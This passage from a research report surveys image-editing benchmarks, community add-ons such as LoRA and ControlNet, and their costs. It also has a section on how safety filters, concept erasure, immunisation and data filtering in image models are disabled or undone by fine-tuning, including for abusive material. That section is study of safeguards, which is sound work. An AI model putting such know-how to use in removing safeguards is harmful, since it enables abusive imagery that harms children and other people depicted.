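average over all edits of √(SC × PQ)

An attractive picture with the wrong content therefore scores badly. Kontext [pro] handles Chinese poorly. Given Chinese instructions, it averaged 7.36 for quality but only 1.11 for semantic consistency. The simple average of these two figures is 4.24, but its overall score was 1.23.

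However, the formula does not separate following the instruction from preserving the rest of the image. Semantic consistency covers both in the VIE-score, which Zhang and colleagues used and which has the same formula. A low score could mean that the model ignored the instruction, or that it followed it but ruined the background.

GEditBench v2 separately scores how well a model follows the editing instruction and how well it preserves the rest of the image. It has 1,200 tasks based on real users' requests, including 100 that fit no standard category. For each task, an AI judge compares two models' results and picks the better one. GPT-4o judges instruction following and visual quality. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate judge for preservation, which they call visual consistency, and it agreed with human experts on about 82% of test pairs.

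They convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Model A's expected chance of beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. The overall rating pools the comparisons from all three categories. The table shows nine of the 16 models, including three closed ones: Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 4.5 and GPT Image 1.5.

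| Model | Following instructions | Visual quality | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,066 | 1,108 | 1,096 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,142 | 1,030 | 1,089 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 1,149 | 846 | 1,071 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 1,083 | 1,025 | 1,019 | 1,039 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 1,060 | 972 | 1,038 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 1,007 | 1,019 | 1,070 | 1,031 |
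| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1,037 | 965 | 1,018 | 1,006 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,023 | 1,109 | 979 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 849 | 900 | 840 | 869 |

GPT Image 1.5 ranks third overall, but only Kontext [dev] rates lower on preservation. Against Nano Banana Pro, the formula gives GPT Image 1.5 a 68% chance of winning on instructions but only 18% on preservation. Someone retouching a family portrait could choose it for its overall rank and find that it had altered the faces.

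GLM-Image has the highest preservation rating of all 16 models, but only because it often barely changes the photograph. Its chance of beating GPT Image 1.5 at following instructions is about 6%.

The same failure may not show up in human ratings. The overall ranking agrees closely with one based on people's votes on other test pictures (rank correlation 0.93), and those voters put GPT Image 1.5 first. They may care more about a successful edit than about preserving the rest of the picture, or they may not notice small changes there.

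### Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2

FLUX.2 [klein] 9B and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 lead the open-weight models in GEditBench v2, with nearly equal overall ratings. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 follows instructions slightly better, while FLUX.2 [klein] 9B preserves more of the photograph. Both are far ahead of Kontext [dev], which [klein] 9B should beat in about 73% of comparisons. FLUX.2 [dev] has a lower overall rating than either [klein] model, even though it is much larger.

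How the models compare also depends on the benchmark. The 4B [klein] model is close to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on GEditBench v2, but its base version is well behind on ImgEdit, partly because it scored only 1.96 in one of the nine categories. The two tests used different versions of the model, which may also explain some of the difference.

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found a similar split between Qwen-Image and Kontext. Qwen-Image scored higher on all eight kinds of high-level edit, but Kontext scored higher on three of the eight kinds of low-level edit (a category that includes sharpening blurred photographs).

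The GEditBench v2 ratings date from March 2026. By October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) was testing newer editors such as Qwen-Image-2.1 and Seedream 5.0.

### What community adapters still add

Even a strong editing model can struggle to show a subject from a new angle. Qwen-Image-Edit responds to prompts such as "turn left 90 degrees", but *Global Pose Control for Generative View Synthesis in Normalized Object Coordinate Space* (2026) describes this ability as rudimentary and unreliable. Part of the problem is that "left" could mean the viewer's left or the subject's.

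Qwen-Image does better with isolated objects. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, it generated new views of scanned objects from their front views. It scored 15.11 on PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, compared with 14.50 for Kontext [pro] and between 13.48 and 15.93 for three specialised models.

In late 2025 a user called dx8152 published *Qwen-Edit-2509-Multiple-angles*, a 236-megabyte LoRA for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 that responds to commands to move the camera, rotate it by 45 degrees, look down from above or switch to a close-up. dx8152 trained it without writing code, through a service on the Chinese model hub ModelScope. After people complained of inconsistent results, dx8152 uploaded a version with more training. The LoRA's page later showed about 152,000 downloads in a month.

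dx8152 also compared the LoRA with the unmodified model and found the LoRA more capable, but noted that the base model "already possessed certain abilities". The comparison has no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Alibaba's next base model then included an ability that had required an add-on for the 2509 version. According to Qwen, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 includes the effects of selected popular community LoRAs, such as better lighting and new viewpoints.

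Users still pair the 2511 model with camera LoRAs. The hosting company fal trained one on 96 viewpoints of the same object, according to Stable Diffusion Art's *Multiple Angle Consistent Character with Qwen Edit LoRA*. Comfy-Org's *Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 Multiple Angles with the 3D Camera Node* describes an official ComfyUI template in which the user moves a virtual camera around the subject and the program writes the matching prompt.

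Part of the LoRA's benefit is that it standardizes prompt wording. *An Evaluation Framework for Generating Multi-View Images of a Person* (2026) tried three phrasings of each camera change on the unmodified models, including Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, because the wording might affect the results. It could use one fixed template with the LoRA.

Popular benchmarks can miss such gains. GEdit-Bench has no tasks that change the viewpoint, as the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) points out, so even a perfect camera adapter would not raise a model's score on it. GEditBench v2 includes camera movement as one of its 23 tasks, and *SpatialEdit* (2026) measures camera error directly, along with how accurately a model moves and rotates objects.

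## How fast and how cheaply did the gains arrive?

Google published DreamBooth on 25 August 2022, three days after Stable Diffusion's public release. Its researchers had developed the method mainly on Imagen, which Google kept closed. On 6 September, 15 days after Stable Diffusion came out, an outside developer opened a repository that ported DreamBooth to it. XavierXiao (2022), in *Dreambooth on Stable Diffusion*, explained the port by saying that neither Imagen nor its weights were available and that people wanted to fine-tune a model with a few examples.

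XavierXiao built the port from the published code for Textual Inversion, changing as little as possible and leaving in unused parts. Training took about 15 minutes on two A6000 workstation graphics cards. After training on three photographs of a large rubbish container, the model could draw it on a beach or on the moon. Pictures of a red version, and of a dog on top of the container, came out less well.

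XavierXiao's first version used only eight generated pictures to preserve the model's general knowledge of a class, while Google's method used about 1,000. Three days later XavierXiao recommended using 100 or 200, and on 20 September found a way to reduce memory use. By October 2024, other developers had made 795 copies of the repository to work from.

### Delays and costs

Delays in the table start from the first public release of each model family, so those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 add-ons start from August 2022, even though that version came out in October. The table gives the amount of data instead where the training time is unclear.

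| Technique | Base model released | Add-on available | Delay | Training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth port | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 6 September 2022 | 15 days | About 15 minutes per subject | Two A6000s |
| InstructPix2Pix | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months | About 25 hours, plus generating the examples | Eight A100s |
| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | February 2023 | Just under 6 months | 100–600 processor-hours for most controls | A100s |
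| T2I-Adapter | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | February 2023 | Just under 6 months | Less than 3 days | Four V100s |
| IP-Adapter | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | August 2023 | 12 months | About 10 million pictures | Eight V100s |
| InstantID | SDXL, July 2023 | January 2024 | 6 months | About 60 million pictures | 48 H800s |
| LoRA for FLUX.1 | 1 August 2024 | By 8 August 2024 | A week at most | About 5 minutes at one hosted service | Hosted, or a home RTX 3090 |
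| LoRA for FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Training tools on the same day | None | 15–45 minutes for the similar FLUX.2 [klein] | Cloud graphics processors |

The delays for Stable Diffusion were longer mostly because researchers first had to invent the methods. DreamBooth was the exception because Google had just published it. By the time FLUX.1 came out, LoRA, ControlNet and IP-Adapter all existed, and outsiders only had to adapt them to a new architecture. A developer releasing a model today can therefore expect the known techniques within days or weeks, but the table can't be used to predict when someone will invent a new one. It also lists only methods that worked.

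### A ratio of 1.8 million to one

Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 A100-hours, according to CompVis. Ruiz and colleagues report five minutes on one A100 to teach it a subject with DreamBooth. The ratio is

(150,000 × 60) / 5 = 1,800,000

XavierXiao's port was slower, taking 15 minutes on two A6000 cards, or 30 card-minutes. The ratio falls to 300,000 to one if a minute on an A6000 counts the same as a minute on an A100.

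Both figures understate the work behind the add-on. DreamBooth starts from a finished base model and would achieve nothing in five minutes without it. The calculation also leaves out what Google spent on inventing the method, including the versions that failed. And it compares training on a single subject with training a model that can draw almost anything. If 1.8 million people each trained the model on one subject, they would together use as much computing as training the base model did.

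Add-ons that teach the model to accept a new kind of input take a much larger share of the computing used for base training. InstructPix2Pix took about 200 A100-hours, roughly 1/735 of the base training, and most ControlNets took between 1/1,500 and 1/250. A ControlNet thus needed 1,200 to 7,200 times as much computing as a DreamBooth subject, but it only has to be trained once because other users can download the result.

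Once the weights and the method are public, adding a subject takes five minutes, and nearly anyone who can rent a graphics processor can afford to do it. Developing a new kind of ability depends more on skilled researchers than on hardware. Zhang and colleagues trained their depth ControlNet on one gaming card, but they had to invent the method first.

### Were the abilities already in the base model?

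Five minutes of training seems too short to teach a network to draw, which suggests that the base model already had most of the ability it needed. Ruiz and colleagues explain that DreamBooth's fine-tuning connects a new dog to what the base model has already learned about dogs.

Textual Inversion supports the same view because it leaves the model's weights frozen and only finds a new input, a single made-up word. Any likeness it achieves was therefore within the unmodified model's reach, though no ordinary prompt produced it. Ruiz and colleagues argue that the method is "limited by the expressiveness of the frozen diffusion model", whereas fine-tuning changes what the model can produce. DreamBooth's better likeness scores fit this argument but don't prove it, since searching beyond a single word might have found a better likeness without changing the weights.

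An adapter's small size is good evidence that the base model already had certain abilities, but poor evidence that it had others. As Mou and colleagues argued, the 5-million-parameter T2I-Adapter suggests that the base model had a latent ability to follow sketches. But a face takes far less space to store than general knowledge of how things look. A 5-megabyte LoRA is large enough to hold dozens of compressed photographs of one person, so its size doesn't show that the base model could already draw that person's face.

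Other gains clearly required data or models from outside the base model. Stable Diffusion v1 had no input for a depth map, so ControlNet had to learn from examples how such a map relates to a picture. InstantID added an outside face-recognition network and 60 million more pictures. Photographs of a private person are also new data if the base model wasn't trained on any pictures of that person. Even for generic pictures of men and women, XavierXiao warned that the base model's output might be too unrealistic to use in training, and suggested real photographs instead.

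Most add-ons seem to combine what the base model already learned with new material. In a DreamBooth picture of a dog on a beach, the lighting, the anatomy and the beach come from the base model, and the markings on the dog's coat come from the user's photographs.

An experiment could separate these contributions. Researchers would train several small base models that differ only in the number of dog pictures in their training data, including one trained on none. They would then apply the same add-on to each, using the same photographs of a user's dog and the same number of steps. If the add-on supplies the ability, all the models should draw the user's dog about equally well. If the ability was already latent in the base model, the one trained without dogs should fail or need far more photographs. The researchers would also search each base model as widely as possible, without changing its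 weights, for prompts, embeddings and starting noise that produce the dog. The best result would set a minimum for what the weights could already do.

Ruiz and colleagues compared a corgi with an unusual backpack and attributed the corgi's higher scores to the base model's familiarity with such dogs. But the backpack may also have scored lower because its odd design is harder to copy.

### How add-ons multiply one another

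Some add-ons make every other add-on for the same base model more useful. LCM-LoRA, which Luo, Tan and colleagues introduced in November 2023, speeds up image generation. Stable Diffusion normally needs 25 to 50 denoising steps. The researchers trained it to finish a picture in about four steps and stored what it learned as a LoRA. Users can combine this LoRA with one for a style or a person to generate those images faster.

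LCM-LoRA for SDXL has 197 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in the full model. The distillation method it uses needed only about 32 A100-hours of training.

Going from 50 steps to four cuts the steps per picture by a factor of 12.5. If a likeness LoRA gives a good picture one time in ten, ten attempts now take 40 steps, fewer than a single attempt took before. An unreliable add-on therefore becomes practical even with the same success rate. The shortcut may somewhat reduce the quality of each picture.

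AnimateDiff does something similar for motion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a module on about 10 million video clips while keeping the image model's weights fixed. Users can insert the module into a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion to generate 16-frame clips. Someone who had fine-tuned the model on drawings of a cartoon character could therefore animate the character without any video of it. To add a new camera movement, such as a zoom, users could train a small LoRA on 20 to 50 example videos in an hour or two.

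Adding more LoRAs does not always help. In *AutoLoRA*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2025) collected 162 popular LoRAs for FLUX.1 [dev] and built a system that picks the ones most relevant to a prompt. A small trained network adjusts how strongly each LoRA acts in every layer. They measured quality with MPS, an automatic score designed to predict which pictures people prefer.

| Test | Without LoRAs | With LoRAs | Change |
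|---|---|---|---|
| Three relevant LoRAs, adjusted automatically | 17.29 | 17.64 | +0.35 |
| Two random LoRAs, simply added | 18.28 | 17.19 | −1.09 |
| Three random LoRAs, simply added | 18.35 | 16.78 | −1.57 |
| Three random LoRAs, adjusted automatically | 18.35 | 18.56 | +0.21 |

The gains are small, and most of the improvement in the first row came from the single most relevant LoRA. The test prompts also suited the system, because Li and colleagues wrote them from sample pictures made with the same 162 LoRAs. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the gain was about 0.2.

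Simply adding three random LoRAs together lowered image quality, and the resulting pictures resembled what each LoRA produces alone less than pictures made with no LoRA did. Random combinations are a harsh test, since users would normally choose LoRAs that suit each other. But the result suggests that add-ons combine best when they do different jobs, such as speed, motion and style, and that a model hub with 100,000 LoRAs offers far fewer than 100,000 squared useful pairs.

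### FLUX.1 and the doubts about distillation

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 on 1 August 2024. Dataconomy's *We tried Flux Realism LoRA and it's 8/10* (2024) reproduces a post from 8 August that compares pictures with and without XLabs AI's LoRA for realistic photographs. According to Segmind's *Putting Flux Realism LoRA to the test*, about a dozen other LoRAs appeared within 15 days of the release. *Flux LoRA Training Tutorial by Araminta* (Harmeet, 2024), published on 13 August, describes an artist training a LoRA at home on an RTX 3090. XLabs AI's *x-flux* also offered training scripts for LoRAs and ControlNets.

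Adapters that take a picture as input came slightly later. Shipley (2024), who was experimenting with FLUX.1, logged an IP-Adapter on 21 August and a ControlNet for several kinds of control on 26 August. Stable Diffusion users had waited 12 months for an IP-Adapter and nearly six months for a ControlNet. However, an add-on can appear well before it is worth using. In *Flux Basics*, Shipley (2024) found that LoRAs for FLUX.1 learned likenesses well from a few pictures, but the early ControlNets were only okay and the IP-Adapter was bad.

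These add-ons arrived despite doubts about whether anyone could fine-tune FLUX.1 at all. Both downloadable versions are distilled, meaning that Black Forest Labs trained them to imitate a slower process:

- **FLUX.1 [dev]** imitates guidance. Ordinarily the program runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. The [dev] version produces the exaggerated result in one run.
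- **FLUX.1 [schnell]** also compresses the many denoising steps into between one and four.

The usual training objective teaches a model to remove noise gradually, which works against the compression in [schnell]. *How to Fine-Tune a FLUX.1-dev LoRA with Code, Step by Step*, a 2025 tutorial from the company Oxen.ai, says that each training step breaks the compression down further and calls training [schnell] directly impossible. This mattered commercially because [schnell], unlike [dev], had a permissive licence.

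In *OpenFLUX.1*, the developer ostris likewise wrote that a distilled model cannot be fine-tuned, but then fine-tuned [schnell] until most of the distillation was gone. The work took many attempts and, by ostris's account, far too much personal money. ComfyUI Wiki's *ostris Releases OpenFLUX.1* (2024) dates the result to early October, about two months after FLUX.1 came out. The new model could serve as a base for further training, but it needed ordinary guidance again, which lost some of the speed that made [schnell] attractive. Ostris's training software also came to include an adapter for training on [schnell] itself.

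The doubts were weaker for [dev], and the LoRAs of August 2024 soon dispelled them. Some users still removed its distillation, hoping for better results. In October, Disienra reported promising but unfinished training on one such version in *Kohya_ss now supports the model. I'm training now*, but gave no measured comparison with ordinary [dev].

Training then became cheap for FLUX.1 too, despite its 12 billion parameters. Shipley's *FLUX LoRA Training* lists a hosted service that trained a LoRA in five minutes for $2. By June 2025, Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* showed how to train one with less than about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory by compressing the frozen weights. The original Stable Diffusion needed roughly that much just to generate a picture.

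### Models released in 2026

Developers now supply the undistilled base models that ostris had to reconstruct. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a distilled version for fast generation and a base version for fine-tuning, so outsiders did not have to remove the distillation before training. RunComfy's *AI Toolkit LoRA Training Guides* now lists 43 guides for different models, including FLUX 3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image-2.1.

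Adding a subject takes about as much effort as it did in 2022, and the resulting images are better. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* recommends five to ten pictures per concept on a desktop machine, and AWS's *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA fine-tuning and image generation* estimates 15 to 45 minutes of training. DreamBooth needed three to five pictures and a similar amount of time, but on a much smaller and weaker model.

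ControlNets also still appear quickly. In mid-January 2026, Tongyi Lab's *The Tongyi Weekly* (2026) presented one for Qwen-Image-2512, a model released the previous month, as an example of community ingenuity, although it came from another Alibaba team. Developers' own updates and community add-ons are now harder to tell apart than they were in 2022.

Withholding the weights stops community add-ons, at least for a time. Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 without weights, The Decoder reported, so outsiders could not attach a LoRA to it, however cheap training had become.

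### Do newer base models leave less to add?

FLUX 3 Image Klein can edit photographs, combine up to ten reference pictures, and place objects inside boxes the user draws. Users of the first Stable Diffusion needed add-ons for these functions, and FLUX.1 users had the add-on In-Context Edit about two months before the official editor. Community add-ons therefore now add less to ordinary editing and rough layout than they used to.

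Newer models have reduced the need for add-ons but not eliminated it. Boxes can fix where a dancer stands but not the angle of an elbow. Specialised adapters still beat FLUX.1 Kontext at reproducing faces, and in Ren and colleagues' tests, LoRAs trained on individuals still improved the likenesses that several newer models produced. Developers also can't train a model on a product that doesn't exist yet.

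Black Forest Labs also expects customers to keep wanting such additions. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) promotes a hosted model with precise editing and consistent use of several references, but the company still offers to license FLUX weights to businesses that want to fine-tune them on "their own data, IP, products or visual style". A sales page is evidence of expected demand rather than a measured gain, but the company would have little reason to make this offer if reference pictures already met every customer's needs.

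A smaller uplift also doesn't mean that modified models have become less capable. Suppose an old base model could do 20% of a set of tasks alone and 60% with add-ons, while a new one can do 70% alone and 90% with them. The uplift has halved, from 40 points to 20, but the new model with add-ons can do 50% more tasks than the old one with add-ons.

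## Did safeguards built into the models survive modification?

If a hobbyist can teach a model to draw a new dog in 15 minutes, someone else may be able to teach it what its developer deliberately left out. How much work that takes depends on the kind of safeguard:

- A filter is a separate program that checks prompts or finished pictures and blocks some of them.
- A licence prohibits certain uses.
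- Data selection keeps unwanted material out of the training pictures.
- Suppression training changes a finished model so that it stops producing a concept.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safety filter, as with the safety classifier in the first Stable Diffusion. Doing so takes no data or training and very little skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable.

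Breaking a licence takes no technical work, but it can have legal consequences. Black Forest Labs requires users of its most capable open-weight models to run filters, and it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. These measures give it some power over businesses that could lose customers, but much less over anonymous people working offline.

Suppression training and data selection both affect the weights, so undoing them takes further training. A model that has undergone suppression training has already learned the concept and may retain much of it, so a little training can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data may never have learned the concept, so someone who wants it has to supply the missing material. But Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make them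 harder to remove.

### What Stable Diffusion 2 left out

The Decoder quotes Emad Mostaque's reason for filtering sexual material out of Stable Diffusion 2's training images: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual material here.) A model trained on images of both might combine them.

The filter used a detector that estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe. The copy of the model card hosted by Microsoft gives a threshold of 0.1, which is low enough to exclude many harmless pictures. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data. Buildings, wildlife and landscapes looked better, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

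Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned a crowdfunding campaign for unrestricted models. Others expected the restrictions to be temporary. Creative Bloq quotes one who told people not to worry, because they would soon be able to generate nude pictures of celebrities. Mostaque told critics they could fine-tune the model on sexual material. He compared the model to a pizza base for the community's toppings and said adding content to a model was much easier than removing it.

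Within weeks, Stability AI loosened the filter, which still removed adult content but fewer harmless pictures, and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the new selection to produce version 2.1. The company said this improved anatomy, hands and art styles. Further training could therefore restore much of what the filter had removed, although Stability AI had more data and computing power than most users.

The filter also failed to completely remove the ability to produce sexually explicit pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 models still produced them.

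### Erased concepts that came back by accident

Training a new base model is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to erase a concept from an existing one. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the erasure lasts when someone later fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

Researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The targets were 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, cars, ships, birds, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen material of the same kind, such as pictures of other celebrities, without trying to bring back the erased concepts. They used automated classifiers to measure how often the models produced those concepts before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

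| Erasure method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | Not usable |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
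| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this return of erased concepts "concept resurgence". In some cases, harmless fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure. Some models produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

UCE was the most stable method. Rather than training the model to forget, it calculates a direct change to the attention weights so that a celebrity's name, for example, acts like "a person". This suits concepts closely tied to a word, but it worked poorly for unsafe content. Even before fine-tuning, the model still produced unsafe pictures for about 65% of the test prompts, so the small change afterwards doesn't show that the safeguard was effective.

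The researchers also analysed a simplified linear diffusion model to explain why erased concepts return. For this model, they proved that

‖P_C(∇L_t)‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

The left side is the strength of the training signal in C, the directions that the erasure cleared. The term 1 − α_t is larger at noisier steps, and γ measures the overlap between C and the directions in which the new pictures push the weights. Any overlap makes fine-tuning push the weights back into the cleared directions. Some overlap seems hard to avoid, because pictures of different celebrities have a lot in common. It is still unknown whether the result extends to real, nonlinear networks.

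Deliberate retraining is a harder test. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), researchers erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then briefly trained a LoRA on each model to restore it. The share of pictures without the style fell only from 92% to 72.5% with AdvUnlearn, but from 99% to zero with CeFlune. The other four, including UCE, ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. UCE withstood harmless fine-tuning but not a deliberate attempt to restore the erased style. AdvUnlearn's result is encouraging, but longer training might have overcome it too.

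### Models designed to resist retraining

Because erasure alone is fragile, some researchers try to "immunise" models against harmful fine-tuning. They simulate an attacker training the model and look for weights that make this training work poorly. *GIFT* (2025) reports that its method resisted malicious fine-tuning better than the earlier methods ESD and IMMA while preserving the model's safe abilities.

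A real attacker may not behave like the simulated one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested this with the styles of individual artists. They measured protection as

100 × (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

U is the average similarity between an artist's work and the pictures a model makes after an attacker trains it. A score of 0 means that immunisation gave no protection, and a negative score means that the immunised model learned the style better than the original did.

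The table gives average scores for three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each column after the first shows a different way the attacker departed from the defender's assumptions.

| Method | Attacker behaves as expected | Different training data | Different training settings | Altered starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 (captions only) | −5.3 | Not reported |

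Under the expected conditions, sample pictures from models immunised with IMMA did not reproduce the artists' styles, but the styles reappeared when the conditions changed. Preparing IMMA for more varied captions or for the attacker's actual training settings did not solve the problem.

Li and colleagues did not test GIFT on images, and they used a base model from 2022, so a newer method or model could do better. But a developer who tests an immunised model only against the expected attack may greatly overestimate its protection. Tampering can also undermine a different kind of protection, in which people slightly alter their own pictures to disrupt training or editing. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes that released models should support this protection and resist attempts to remove that support by altering the weights. It remains an open question how to extend such resistance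 to existing protection tools without making the model less useful.

### Can filtered data do better?

The most encouraging evidence comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model with little knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They removed documents on certain biology topics from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

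The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after training were more than ten times easier to undo. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, and no safeguard withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data rather than paying for more computing. The harmless substitute material they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They also suspect filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

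Filtering training data is less promising for images. Pictures of people are easy to find, and checking them takes no expertise. An image model can also combine things it learned separately, such as a fox and a spacesuit, so it may still be able to produce a prohibited combination if the developer removes only pictures of that combination. To prevent this, the developer must remove pictures of at least one of the things being combined, which may be a large and mostly harmless part of the data.

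Creţu and colleagues tested this approach by removing pictures of children from the training data. For ethical and legal reasons, they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for abusive material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the pictures of children. In the datasets of billions of pictures that developers commonly use, this would leave millions of pictures of children in place.

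Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. The filtered models needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of producing the target. If a single prompt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A 95% chance of at least one success in 12 prompts corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per prompt. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered models. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers trained the models to depict a particular child.

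Researchers tested whether perfect filtering of the training data would work better by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They couldn't produce the character with prompts alone. After they trained a LoRA on a small set of pictures from the web, 87 out of 100 results showed the character wearing glasses. The training had added only the character, since the model could already generate glasses.

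Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering of images of children from training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". Their stand-in for prohibited material combines two common, harmless things, so it may be easier to restore than some prohibited material. Filtering out both things might also make restoring the combination harder, but they did not test this. Filtering out children already had side effects. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and women generated for the prompt "mother" looked older.

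### Does a higher barrier prevent misuse?

Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic pictures and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress abusive results. The company argues that these measures "should raise the expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone who wants to restore unsafe behaviour, but Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 did not measure that barrier.

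A safeguard that makes a model harder to modify may not help much if one capable person can get past it and share the result. Suppose a safeguard increases the work of making a harmful add-on from 10 hours to 1,000. Most people would probably give up if they had to do this work themselves, but if one person does it and 10,000 others download the file, the work comes to six minutes per user. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and people also share abusive image adapters.

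The barrier could still help because fewer people have 1,000 hours and the necessary skill, and the delay gives developers and model hubs time to respond. An add-on for one architecture generally doesn't fit another, so someone may have to repeat the work for each new model family. If hubs quickly remove harmful files, fewer people can use one person's work.

The image experiments give reason to doubt that the technical barrier is high, but most used older models and harmless substitutes for abusive material. In a more direct test, Black Forest Labs would withhold a harmless concept from FLUX.2, using the same methods it uses for abusive material. Researchers would then give people of varying skill access to FLUX.2 and to a comparable model without such safeguards, and record how much time, data and computing each person needed to restore the concept and how good the results were.

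Testing how slowly a model relearns an erased concept could rank safeguards differently from ordinary red-teaming. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), one modification to ESD reduced the model's nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224. It also lowered the relearning score from 538 to 524, which means the model that looked safer relearned the concept slightly faster.

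To learn how much sharing matters, researchers would need to know more than how hard models are to modify. They would need to track how soon working modified versions appear after a release, how many people make them independently, how often others download them, and whether copies reappear after hubs remove them. Making modification harder will prevent little misuse if a few makers supply nearly all users and their files stay available. It could prevent much more if most abusers make their own versions, or if hubs remove shared files before many people download them.

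## What were the add-ons used for?

Most public evidence about how people use add-ons comes from model hubs, which record uploads, downloads, tags and sample pictures. These records show what people make and share, but rarely what they do with a file after downloading it.

### Artists and businesses

*Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works* (2022) reports interviews with 28 visual artists from fields such as fine art and applied art. The artists found it hard to fit the image models of the time into their work.

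Add-ons gave artists more control. According to *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024), a study of generative AI in arts universities, ControlNet gave artists a simpler way to direct a picture's composition, which had previously required assorted tactics. The study links LoRA's popularity among AI artists to its quick training and modest hardware needs. It describes LoRAs for styles, general aesthetics and particular subjects.

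*Seizing the Means of Production* (2024) studies artists who craft and adapt their own models. *BLK-Assist* (2026) proposes methods for artist-led work with generative models. In *LACE* (2025), participants rated a text-only workflow and one with image editing on seven-point scales for satisfaction, usability and their sense of owning the result.

This research gives good reasons to think that add-ons help artists, but interviews and ratings can't show how many artists use them or how much finished work depends on them. The evidence on designers, film-makers and scientists seems weaker. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) lists uses of text-to-image models in urban architecture, animation, education and advertising, but these aren't specific to add-ons. Black Forest Labs offers fine-tuning licences, which suggests that businesses want custom models.

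### What people upload and download

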